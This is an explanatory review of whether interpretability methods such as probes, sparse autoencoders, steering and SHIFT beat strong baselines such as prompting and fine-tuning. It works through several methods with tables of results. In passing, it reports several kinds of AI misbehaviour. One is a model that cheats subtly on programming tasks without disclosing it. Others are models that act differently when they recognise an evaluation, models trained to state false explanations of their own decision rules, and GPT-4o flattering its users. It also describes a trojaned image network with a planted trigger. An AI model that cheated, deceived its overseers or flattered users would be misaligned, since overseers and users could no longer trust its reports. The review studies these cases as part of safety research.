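# Cases where interpretability-derived methods beat strong baselines

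## What interpretability methods read and change inside a model

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. A language model contains millions or billions of numerical weights set by an automatic training process, so developers know how the model learned but cannot look up what it learned. Researchers hope that studying its internal computations will help with practical tasks, such as removing a bias from a hiring tool, detecting a harmful conversation or finding out why a model gave an odd answer. An interpretability-derived method uses the model's internal activations, or features found in them, for such a task. A baseline, or comparator, is another method for the same task. The most important baselines use only inputs, outputs, training data or ordinary training.

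It is still an open question whether examining a model's internals is worth the resources it takes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested. They also note that this work takes researchers' time and computing power and slows experiments.

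### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer adds a vector that it computes partly from the vectors at earlier positions. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position, and in current models it usually has thousands of entries.

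Information in these models flows only forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar", the model has processed the same two words in both sentences, so the activation there is the same whether "bar" means a pub or a rod. The activations can differ only at later positions.

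The result depends on which tokens' activations are read and how they are combined. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, built detectors for harassment and violence from the activations of an OpenAI chat model. They could use the activation at the last token of a passage, or take the largest value of each activation entry across all tokens. Averaging over the tokens, after scaling each activation to the same length, made the detectors substantially worse than using the last token alone.

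### A concept as a direction

The simplest way for an activation to represent a concept is as a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a well-known example from word vectors. The step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". That shared step is a gender direction, and adding it to "king" gives a point near "queen".

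It is less clear how many features correspond to directions. A popular set of word vectors was 75% accurate on one kind of analogy test but less than 30% accurate on a larger test. Language models also seem to place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) says it is almost certainly false that every feature in today's language models is a direction, though it finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some human-readable features over a useful range.

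A linear classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. In a small model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction makes sense only for a stated model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset.

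### Finding a direction and removing it

The way to find a direction with the least compute is to subtract one average activation from another. Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands, and a model produced the four activations below, two for sentences about women and two for sentences about men. The average is (5, 4) for the sentences about women and (2, 0) for the sentences about men. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives the unit direction u = (0.6, 0.8).

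| Sentence about | Activation h | Score h · u | Activation after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a woman | (4, 3) | 4.8 | (1.12, −0.84) |
| a woman | (6, 5) | 7.6 | (1.44, −1.08) |
| a man | (1, 1) | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| a man | (3, −1) | 1.0 | (2.40, −1.80) |

The score is the dot product of the activation with u, which is the sum of the pairwise products of their entries. For the first sentence, that is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. A high score suggests that the sentence is about a woman, so the direction can serve as a detector. Adding a multiple of u to the activation while the model runs also changes the model's behaviour, pushing its output towards the concept. This technique is called steering.

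Removal goes by the name of ablation. For a direction, the formula is

h′ = h − (h · u) u

which subtracts exactly the part of the activation that lies along u. The first sentence loses 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84) and ends at (1.12, −0.84). Every score along u is now zero, and both groups have the same average, (1.28, −0.96).

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed this procedure, called Mean Projection, to remove protected attributes from text representations. It also noted a weakness, which is that a few outliers can pull an average away from most of the data. *LEACE* (2023) later proved that if the averages are equal, no linear predictor can recover a two-valued concept better than a constant guess. Removing a direction found in some other way doesn't guarantee this. *Null It Out* (2020) explains that after the direction one trained classifier uses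 is removed, a new classifier can often still recover the concept from other directions.

### Linear probes, AUROC and distribution shift

A linear probe is a small classifier that learns its direction from labelled examples. Training starts with a vector w, computes the score h · w for each activation h, converts the score into a probability, and adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Unlike difference of means, which uses only the two averages, a probe uses whatever best separates the labelled examples, including accidents of the dataset.

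The usual measure for a detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. In the table, every woman's sentence scores higher than every man's, so the AUROC is 1.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested many such detectors on 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Difference of means reached an average AUROC of 0.942 and linear probes 0.940. The paper then used the same directions for steering. A language model rated each steered text for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the three ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 2. Difference of means scored 0.239 and probes 0.098.

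A direction that detects a concept well can thus work poorly for changing it. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same point about image models, where a classifier may separate two classes even if there is no consistent direction for editing the concept.

Detectors can also fail under distribution shift, when the data they are used on differ from the data they were fitted on. Tillman and Mossing tested this by moving their detectors between English and other languages, and between chat conversations and other text. They got better results by first asking the model whether the passage contained, say, violence, and then probing its activations. The gain was largest under such shifts and when labelled examples were scarce.

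### Sparse autoencoders

Difference of means and probes both require someone to name a concept in advance and collect examples of it. Reading single entries of an activation doesn't avoid this requirement, because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separately trained network meant to find concepts without labels. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features, called latents, from a large learned dictionary.

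The SAE works in two steps. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a constant vector and sets small values to zero:

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

The result z is the sparse code, a very long list in which almost every number is zero. The decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation:

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

Each row of W_dec is one latent's direction. The SAE is trained to rebuild x accurately, with a penalty for using many latents at once. Tillman and Mossing used an SAE with about 512,000 latents, of which 64 were active for a typical token. At the word "nurse", for example, the code might hold 3.1 for a latent about hospitals, 0.8 for one about women, and a few dozen other non-zero values.

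The reconstruction is never perfect. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that its SAEs missed 1–15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. To ablate a latent, a researcher sets its value in the code to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and decodes. When Jørgensen and Hansen edit a latent, they add back what the SAE missed, which keeps the rest of the activation unchanged.

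People or language models label a latent by studying the texts on which it is active, and these labels can be wrong. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent labelled "references to coffee" that sometimes stood for beans. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) proposes choosing latents by their effect on the output, which improves steering considerably. With latents chosen this way, SAEs steered better than any other activation method in the comparison on one layer and reached 90.7% of the best score on another. Badly chosen latents may therefore explain much of the poor early record of SAEs in steering.

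### Access, readable features and mechanism

People use "interpretability" to mean three different things. The first is access to activations, which means only that someone can read or alter the numbers a model computes as it runs. Training a probe to detect harassment requires this access and some labeled examples, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the direction the probe finds.

Readable features are parts of the activation that a person can examine and name. With an SAE, someone can look through the active latents in an occupation classifier, notice one about gender, and decide that the classifier shouldn't use it. That decision depends on the latent being labelled correctly.

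A mechanism is an account of how the model gets from input to answer. Marks and colleagues worked one out for verb agreement in Pythia-70M, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms. Others detect where an inserted clause begins, and the model uses them to move information about the subject to the end of that clause. The researchers tested the account by setting everything outside it to average values. The 86 components in the account then recovered about a fifth of the model's performance on the task, so most of that performance remained unexplained, even though the grammatical rule is simple.

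Practical methods rely on these three things to very different degrees. A monitoring probe needs only access to the model's internals, while deleting unwanted latents also requires readable features. Few practical tasks require a full mechanism. When a probe beats its rivals, the result shows that activations are useful but isn't evidence that anybody understands the model. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling a probe mechanistic only when researchers intervene on the direction it found and test the effect.

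### The usual rivals

Interpretability methods are often compared with four baselines. Prompting puts an instruction in the input, such as "do not consider the applicant's gender". Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the desired behaviour, updating either all its weights or, as in the popular LoRA method, small added matrices. Data editing changes the model's training data or input, for instance by deleting names and pronouns. The fourth baseline is a second model that reads the text and judges, for example, whether a conversation contains threats.

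Judges and probes need different resources, which makes them harder to compare. Tillman and Mossing explain that a judge needs no labelled examples but has to process the text again, while a probe reuses numbers the model has already computed but may need many labels. A comparison is fair only if each method may use the same data, access, labour and computing power.

Prompting has proved especially hard to beat. Bhalla and colleagues tried to make four language models mention ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, in reply to 210 open-ended prompts. They compared SAEs, probes and steering vectors with two "lens" methods, which use the model's output matrix to translate an activation into the words it favours. They checked whether the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens and whether the text still made sense. Strong edits made the models repeat words in loops. The lenses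 did best among the interventions on activations, with success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while the text stayed close to its normal coherence. Asking for the topic in the prompt beat all the interventions on three of the models. The researchers could not test this on the fourth, GPT-2 small, because it was not trained to follow instructions.

Results like this are why claimed wins are doubted. Wu and colleagues found the same order when steering on their 500 concepts, with prompting scoring 0.894 and SAEs 0.165. Their detection results narrowly favoured activations. Difference of means scored 0.942, a language-model judge 0.929, and a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, 0.914. Newer methods have closed part of the gap in steering. Jørgensen and Hansen used better labels to bring SAEs close to LoRA, though still short of prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports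 results that compare favourably with prompting on AxBench but not on more complex instructions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that prompting did better on AxBench, while the new method did better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. The winner depends on the task and on how carefully each method was implemented, so beating a carelessly built baseline is weak evidence that a method is better.

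## What counts as beating a strong baseline

Samuel Marks, who led the *Sparse Feature Circuits* study, worries that an interpretability finding may be an accident of the method that only looks like an insight into the model, or may be true but unimportant. As an example of an unimportant finding, he imagines a rare numerical error that makes GPT-2's vector for the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times as long as it should be, a discovery nobody could use. His remedy for both is to use a finding to solve a problem that other methods can't solve, since an illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it.

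The problem has to be a downstream task, meaning one whose goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability. Making a model more honest qualifies, but finding the circuit for verb agreement doesn't, because only an interpretability method could do it.

### Three kinds of demonstration

Marks sorts demonstrations by what the competing methods are allowed to do. In an example from his essay *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, a hospital group wants a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. All its X-rays with pneumonia come from hospital A and all those without it come from hospital B, so ordinary training produces a classifier that tells the two hospitals apart.

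In a fair comparison, every method gets the same access to the network and the same X-rays, and no one may collect new ones. An interpretability researcher might look for features that respond to the hospital's scanner and ablate them, while a researcher using a baseline method might crop the images or blur the scanner's markings.

In a comparison with no restrictions, researchers using the competing method may also collect X-rays of healthy patients from hospital A. That would probably solve the problem, though Marks notes that it could require moving sick patients between hospitals and spending a lot of money.

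A demonstration in the wild must also address a problem that arose naturally. In the X-ray example, a real hospital would have these X-rays and need the classifier, and the interpretability method would have to beat whatever the hospital's own engineers could do in practice.

Marks asks only for fair fights, even on toy problems. He thinks they provide most of the evidence that an insight is real, while the harder demonstrations also depend on which problems are likely to occur. He counts his own method SHIFT, which removed gender from a profession classifier, as a fair fight, though he says collecting new data would certainly work better.

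### The argument from a win

Getting from a successful demonstration to a real insight takes four premises:

1. The task is a downstream task.
2. The method beat every comparator that the researchers tested with the same affordances, meaning the same data, model access, human effort and computing power.
3. No untested comparator with those affordances would match it.
4. The gain comes from the interpretability-derived part of the method, and not from extra information, human judgement or computing power.

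The conclusion is that the insight is real and useful for that task, but not necessarily for others. A method can also lose even though the insight behind it is sound. Marks gives the example of neuroscience, which he thinks has produced plenty of genuine knowledge but, as far as he knows, never a truth serum that works better than alcohol.

The first premise is usually the easiest to check. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper on how the field should judge its work, Orgad, Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often judge interpretability methods too leniently by comparing them only with each other. Tasks such as reconstructing activations accurately encourage this, because prompting and fine-tuning can't do them.

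Predicting what a model will do on new inputs counts as a downstream task because a rival method can attempt it by questioning the model. This case is less obvious because the task sounds like interpretability.

The definition of interpretability also matters. Marks reserves the word for techniques that rely on a person's understanding of the model's internal computation. By his definition, a probe that only sorts harmful conversations from harmless ones isn't interpretability, however well it performs. A probe's win over a baseline can still satisfy all four premises if the claimed insight is that the activations hold information useful for the task.

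### Saliency maps and trivial rivals

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a network's decision. When the network classifies an image as a bird, the map might highlight the bird's outline, eye and beak, which looks like a convincing explanation. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied saliency techniques to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about birds, and some of the maps looked about as convincing as before. The techniques that produced those maps were apparently doing something close to edge detection, which needs no trained network. Comparing saliency techniques only with one another would not have revealed this, so a win in such a comparison would have failed on the third premise.

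Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, reports a later test that measured the problem. He and his coauthors used an image network with a trojan, a planted flaw that makes the network give a wrong answer whenever a small trigger pattern appears in the image. The correct saliency map therefore has the value 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. They scored 16 saliency methods, a simple edge detector and a blank map of all zeros by the average difference between each map and the correct one. Most of the saliency methods beat the edge detector most of the time. All but one, a fairly simple method that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013, lost to the blank map almost every time.

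The scoring rule explains part of this result. Suppose the trigger covers 2% of the image. The blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels and right everywhere else, so its average error is 0.02. A map that marks the whole trigger correctly but gives every other pixel a faint value of 0.05 has an average error of 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049, more than twice as large, even though anyone looking at it would find the trigger at once. Casper says that a map can lose to the blank map and still be informative. He adds that the blank map isn't a strong baseline, because a map that marked a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else would beat it.

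Saliency methods may therefore be more useful to people than these scores suggest. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher, told Marks about a team that used saliency maps to discover that some of its images contained the label as text, though Marks had not looked into the details. Casper knows of one study in which highlighting the influential words taught researchers something new. The highlighting helped people write inputs that fooled a text classifier, but the process took a lot of human labour.

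### Rivals that nobody tested

Marks asks researchers to beat the best baseline that exists, not just the best one they know of. This is hard, because no experiment can show that a method beats baselines it wasn't tested against. After publishing SHIFT, Marks learned that deleting gendered words from the training texts was competitive with it.

One safeguard is to include very simple methods among the baselines. *How to train your model organism* (2026) does this in a study of models with planted decision rules. Some of the rules are so simple that anyone can read them off the observed answers or recover them by looking up similar cases. The study uses these methods as the minimum baseline that any interpretability tool has to beat.

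A claimed win is also more believable when there is a reason to expect the baselines to fail. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that ordinary training is very good at fixing any problem that people can see in a model's outputs. If developers have examples of a model flattering its users, they can fine-tune it on better examples, so a claimed win for interpretability on that task probably means that somebody built the fine-tuning baseline badly. Ordinary training fails in the X-ray example because developers can't use the data to separate the disease from the hospital. Marks also describes a model that cheats on programming tasks in ways too subtle for reviewers to catch, and doesn't disclose it. The model may represent internally that it is cheating, but its outputs don't give developers a reliable signal to train on.

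### Giving every method the same questions

Matching affordances is straightforward in principle. Marks's example is a technique that makes a model more honest by using its activations and some data about honesty. The fair baselines are instructing the model to be honest, prompting it with examples from the data, and fine-tuning it on the data. Matching is harder when the methods involve questioning the model. The benchmark AuditBench gave its black-box auditor, which saw only inputs and outputs, a large budget for questioning the model, but gave its SAE method results on a fixed set of 50 prompts.

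Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a stricter comparison in *Pando*. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Gemma 2 model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy learned a randomly generated rule that used one to four of those facts. Some copies also learned to explain their real rule, some learned to state a false one, and the rest had no training in explanation.

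For every method, GPT-5.1 then received the same ten inputs along with the model's answers. It used these to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The methods differed only in what else GPT-5.1 received. Gradients measure how much the model's answer would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Relevance patching is a related technique that traces the answer back through the layers using different rules. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4.1's predictions that matched the model's decisions, with a margin of about two points either way.

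| Added to the ten examples | No training in explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Vote among decision trees (no language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the models worked best when they explained themselves truthfully. When they didn't, gradients and relevance patching beat the ten examples alone by about three to five points. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which reads activations as words) didn't reliably help.

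The win looks smaller against the baseline in the last row, a simple program that lists decision trees consistent with the ten examples and predicts by a vote among them. Relevance patching beat it by 2.6 points where the models had no training in explanation, but by only 0.2 points where the explanations were false. The program had an advantage because it searched only decision trees, and the rule was a decision tree. Even so, most of the reported gain is over a language model that didn't make full use of its ten examples.

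Giving the methods an equal number of questions also limits the comparison, because a real auditor could often ask the model more questions and choose each one based on earlier answers. Relevance patching led by about ten points with only three examples, and the gap narrowed as the number grew. The results support gradient methods when an auditor can ask only a few questions, but are weaker evidence for audits where asking more is easy.

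In a personal recap, one of *Pando*'s creators trusts its negative results more than its positive ones. The facts that decided each case corresponded closely to particular words in the input, which favors gradient-based methods and may not be true in real audits. However, the SAEs were trained on the original model and not trained further on the fine-tuned copies, so better-fitted SAEs might have helped more.

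### Where the gain comes from

A method that wins may still owe its win to something other than the model's internals. Zhong and colleagues worry most about one version of this, which they call the elicitation confounder. If a model will reveal its rule when asked, a tool that appears to read the rule from the activations may only be helping the auditor to ask well. They prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

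Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

D is the record of questions and answers, V is the model's own explanation, W is the interpretability tool's output, X is a new input and Y is the model's decision on it. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the listed information. I measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If W adds no information, I is zero and accuracy cannot improve. If I is 0.02, the gain in accuracy is at most √0.01, or ten percentage points.

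The limit applies to perfect predictors, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. With the same ten examples, the tree-voting program did better than GPT-5.1 in all three settings. A tool can therefore raise an imperfect auditor's score by organising information the auditor already had, without adding any from inside the model.

Several controls help find the source of a gain. Suppose a researcher deletes 50 latents with labels about gender, and a classifier becomes fairer. The researcher should also try deleting 50 random latents that are about as active. If the classifier improves equally, the gain didn't depend on the labels, and removing almost anything would have helped. Orgad and colleagues call the property this control tests specificity. They also ask whether the model's unrelated abilities stay intact after the change.

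Another control is to train a probe on the raw activations. Suppose a classifier that uses SAE latents detects threats better than a second model reading the text. If the same kind of classifier, trained on the raw activations with the same labels, does equally well, then access to the activations explains the win and the SAE contributed nothing.

When a person chooses which latents to delete, the comparison should control for their judgement. For the baseline, someone should spend the same number of hours studying the training texts and choosing which words to delete. The baseline should also get the same number of model runs.

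An SAE has its own training data, which can contain examples that no other method saw, and this extra information is easy to overlook. *Pando* left its SAEs untuned partly because training them on relevant data might have leaked further questions and answers.

Zhong and colleagues also tested directly whether their tools responded to the rules the models had learned. On the car-buying models, each tool scored every fact's importance. Whether a fact belonged to the model's rule explained about 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, 19% for plain gradients, and at most 2.3% for the other tools. Almost half of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended simply on which fact it was, such as the car's colour or brand. The logit lens was picking up the input's subject matter, which is much the same whichever rule the model has learned. This is good evidence that the gradient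 methods' gain came from the model's internals.

### Whether usefulness is the right standard

The four premises are about what a win would prove, but researchers disagree about whether interpretability research should need wins at all. Marks wants more researchers, though not all, to show applications, which he values mainly as a check on whether an insight is real.

Casper cares more about the use itself. On AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety, Daniel Filan asked him why he didn't emphasize the basic science of neural networks more. Casper first answered that very capable systems might arrive soon, in which case many people should be building tools that can evaluate them. He criticizes saliency methods for the same reason. They show which parts of an input a network attends to, but he thinks an engineer could learn as much by watching how the network handles a set of test inputs.

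Orgad and colleagues define usefulness more broadly, calling research actionable if it guides decisions that people would not otherwise have taken, for a purpose outside interpretability. For example, it can help a doctor learn when to overrule a diagnostic model, or a chess grandmaster learn a new idea from the program AlphaZero. Because a changed decision isn't always a better one, they also want the benefit tested, with prompting and fine-tuning as baselines when the research changes a model's output. Their paper discusses David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research on the grounds that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept that some work won't have a use for years, but they want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible.

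In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, puts more faith in theory. He thinks deep causal theories always lead to new techniques eventually, and points out that number theory seemed useless until modern encryption. Such examples can't show how often theories become useful, because they leave out the fields that never found a use. Potts also says that interpretability has already improved models. For example, Zeiler and Fergus used their 2013 method to find a better image classifier. He also counts free-form analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes successes easier to find but makes them weaker evidence for the specialised methods.

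Potts is much less positive about interpretability for safety, and in August 2025 he could not name a success story there. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used the model's activations to find or fix the problem. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

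Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has moved towards more practical research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that projects include a proxy task, a measurable test that stops researchers from fooling themselves. It also allows curiosity-driven research, as long as a proxy task checks the result. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes research on models that behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. Subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another worked, while attempts at near-complete reverse engineering did not help.

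*The pragmatic interpretability trap* calls this approach appealing but "quietly broken", and objects to keeping the tools of interpretability while judging them by a chosen metric. The objection has some merit, since a probe can beat a baseline without explaining anything. The fourth premise, which concerns what caused the gain, covers only part of the problem.

Other critics say that an elegant theory needs no application to justify it. Marks imagined Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defending his work to the head of AT&T, which funded his laboratory. Marks thought Shannon should point to a problem that only his theory could solve. One reader thought Shannon should appeal to the theory's elegance instead, because information theory turned out to be useful far outside its original field and elegance was the best way to predict that.

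Marks replied that one working application is stronger evidence of broad usefulness than elegance is. Plenty of elegant mathematics has no use. He accepts that after enough applications, another adds less evidence than elegance does, but he thinks the first very likely adds more. If an elegant framework still has no application after a reasonable time, its elegance is no longer a strong reason to expect one.

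His reply concerns whether a theory will be useful, and someone who values explanation for its own sake can accept it and still seek explanations. Darwin's theory explained observations that anyone could check, but by a strict test of usefulness it would have earned no credit until farmers used it to breed better crops. Researchers can test explanations of neural networks in a similar way, without any practical application, by using them to predict what a model will do on new inputs. Zhong and colleagues set this task, and most of the tools they tried did no better on it than ten examples alone.

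## Removing a spurious cue when the training data cannot reveal it

SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) is the method that Marks counts as a fair fight. It is meant to repair classifiers that rely on a spurious cue, a property that predicts the label in the training data but that the classifier shouldn't use. Marks and colleagues tried it on an extreme case, in which a person's gender always predicted their profession.

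### Two rules that fit the same data

The test uses biographies from *Bias in Bios*, a 2019 study of gender bias in automated hiring. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations by searching web pages for lines that begin with a name followed by a phrase such as "is a nurse". A classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest of the biography, and the pronouns show the person's gender.

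Marks and colleagues kept only nurses and professors. They trained their classifiers on an ambiguous set, which contains only male professors and female nurses, and tested them on a balanced set with equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and profession. The table shows what two simple rules would predict. The gender rule labels every man a professor and every woman a nurse, while the profession rule labels each person with their real job.

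| | Professors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Men | In the training data. Both rules predict "professor". | Missing from the training data. The gender rule predicts "professor", the profession rule "nurse". |
| Women | Missing from the training data. The gender rule predicts "nurse", the profession rule "professor". | In the training data. Both rules predict "nurse". |

Neither rule makes a mistake on the training data, and the problem goes deeper than a tie between two rules. Code professors and men as 0, and nurses and women as 1. Every training example then has the same value for profession, yᵢ, as for gender, gᵢ. For any classifier f and any loss ℓ, which measures how wrong a prediction is, it follows that

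(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), gᵢ)

Training a classifier to recognise professions on these biographies is therefore the same calculation as training one to recognise gender. More biographies of the same two kinds would not help. The common remedy of giving extra weight to cases where the cue and the label disagree would not help either, because there are no such cases.

Training still produces a single classifier, which tends to rely on whichever property is easier to read from the model's activations. In Pythia-70M that was mostly gender. On the balanced set, the classifier's answers matched people's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time.

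Learning the profession rule requires information from outside the labelled data. Labelled examples of male nurses would be enough, but the problem setup excludes them. SHIFT uses the two sources that remain, a person's knowledge of what the labels mean and unlabelled text that helps that person understand the model.

### How SHIFT works

The original classifier is a linear probe trained on the residual stream at one layer, averaged over all the tokens in a biography. The researchers also need SAEs for many places in the model.

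They begin by estimating how much each latent contributes to the probe's success on the ambiguous set. They measure success with the loss m = −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The effect of a latent with value a is the change in the loss when they set that latent to zero:

IE = m(x with a = 0) − m(x)

Each SAE has more than 16,000 latents, so running the model again for every one of them would take too long. A gradient gives a quick estimate:

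IE ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (0 − a)

Suppose a latent has the value 3 and the gradient is −0.2. Setting the latent to zero would raise the loss by about −0.2 × −3 = 0.6, so the latent was helping the classifier. This estimate is poor if the gradient changes as the latent goes to zero, so the researchers average the gradient over ten points along the way. They add up each latent's effects over the tokens in a biography, average the totals over all biographies, and keep the latents with the largest effects. This left 67 latents in Pythia-70M and 46 in the larger Gemma-2-2B.

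These effects don't show whether a latent represents gender or profession, because latents for "she" and "nurse" both lower the loss on the ambiguous set. A person therefore has to judge each latent from the texts that activate it most and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. One latent was active on words about women and promoted "husband" and "née", so the researchers rejected it as irrelevant to the job. They kept another that was active on "RN" and "nurse". In all, they rejected 55 of the 67 latents in Pythia and 43 of the 46 in Gemma.

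This step depends on people being able to interpret the latents. Raters with a background in machine learning gave the 30 most influential latents for this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the 30 most influential neurons, which are single entries of an activation. When the researchers tried SHIFT with neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and abandoned that version.

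The researchers then set the rejected latents to zero whenever the model runs. As an optional last step, they retrain the probe on the ambiguous set, using activations from the edited model. The gender rule still fits the labels as well as it did before, so retraining can help only if the edit has removed enough information about gender to make profession easier for the probe to use.

### What the test found

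The table gives results on the balanced set in percent. A perfect profession classifier would match gender 50% of the time, because half the people in each profession are men. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy at predicting profession among the four combinations of profession and gender.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
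|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Latents chosen using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
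| Neurons chosen using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Oracle, trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Retrained SHIFT came within three points of the oracle on every measure, although it had no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

The improvement came from the unfamiliar groups, female professors and male nurses. Because all four groups are the same size, accuracy on the familiar groups, male professors and female nurses, equals profession accuracy plus gender accuracy, minus 50. Accuracy on the unfamiliar groups equals profession accuracy minus gender accuracy, plus 50. The original Pythia classifier was right about 99.3% of people in the familiar groups and 24.5% of those in the unfamiliar ones. After SHIFT and retraining, accuracy fell about four points to 95.1% on the familiar groups and rose about 67 points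 to 91.1% on the unfamiliar ones.

Gemma needed the retraining much more than Pythia did. Ablation alone cut its accuracy on the familiar groups from 99.6% to 77.5%, so the edit had damaged useful information along with the cue. Retraining raised that accuracy to 97.4% without restoring the bias. An earlier version of the paper by Marks and colleagues concluded that ablation provided most of the improvement, but it had the same Pythia results and no Gemma experiment. On Gemma, ablation added about 8 points of profession accuracy and retraining added another 19.

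The published version also added the control with random latents. This control is fairly weak because most latents are inactive on any given text, and deleting inactive ones changes almost nothing. Deleting random latents as active as the rejected ones would have been a harder test. The comparison with neurons provides some further evidence. The researchers picked the neurons using gender labels from the balanced set, which SHIFT didn't have, and still got much worse results. The neurons that mattered most for gender also mattered for profession.

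The concept bottleneck is the only baseline in the table that is competitive with SHIFT. It uses 20 words chosen by hand, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". For each biography, it measures how similar the model's average activation is to the activation for each word. A probe is then trained on only those 20 similarities, so it can make little use of gender. On Gemma, the bottleneck beat the version of SHIFT without retraining by 14 points. But because the bottleneck involves training a new probe, retrained SHIFT is the fairer comparison, and it beat the bottleneck by about 5 points on Gemma and 10 on Pythia.

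But the concept bottleneck also reads the model's activations, as do all the other methods in the table, so the published comparison can't show whether the activations were needed.

### Ten latents and a list of words

Tim Hua, an AI safety researcher, later reran the Pythia experiment, starting from a result Diego Caples had shared with him, and concluded that the task is too simple to show whether SHIFT is useful. Ten of the 55 rejected latents come from the SAE for the embedding, which is the vector the model assigns to each token before any layer runs. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so an embedding latent can respond only to particular tokens. Setting the one for "she" to zero is close to deleting the word from the biography.

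Hua ablated the two groups of latents separately, without retraining the probe:

| Latents ablated | Profession accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| The 10 at the embedding | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| The other 45 | 84 | 58.5 |

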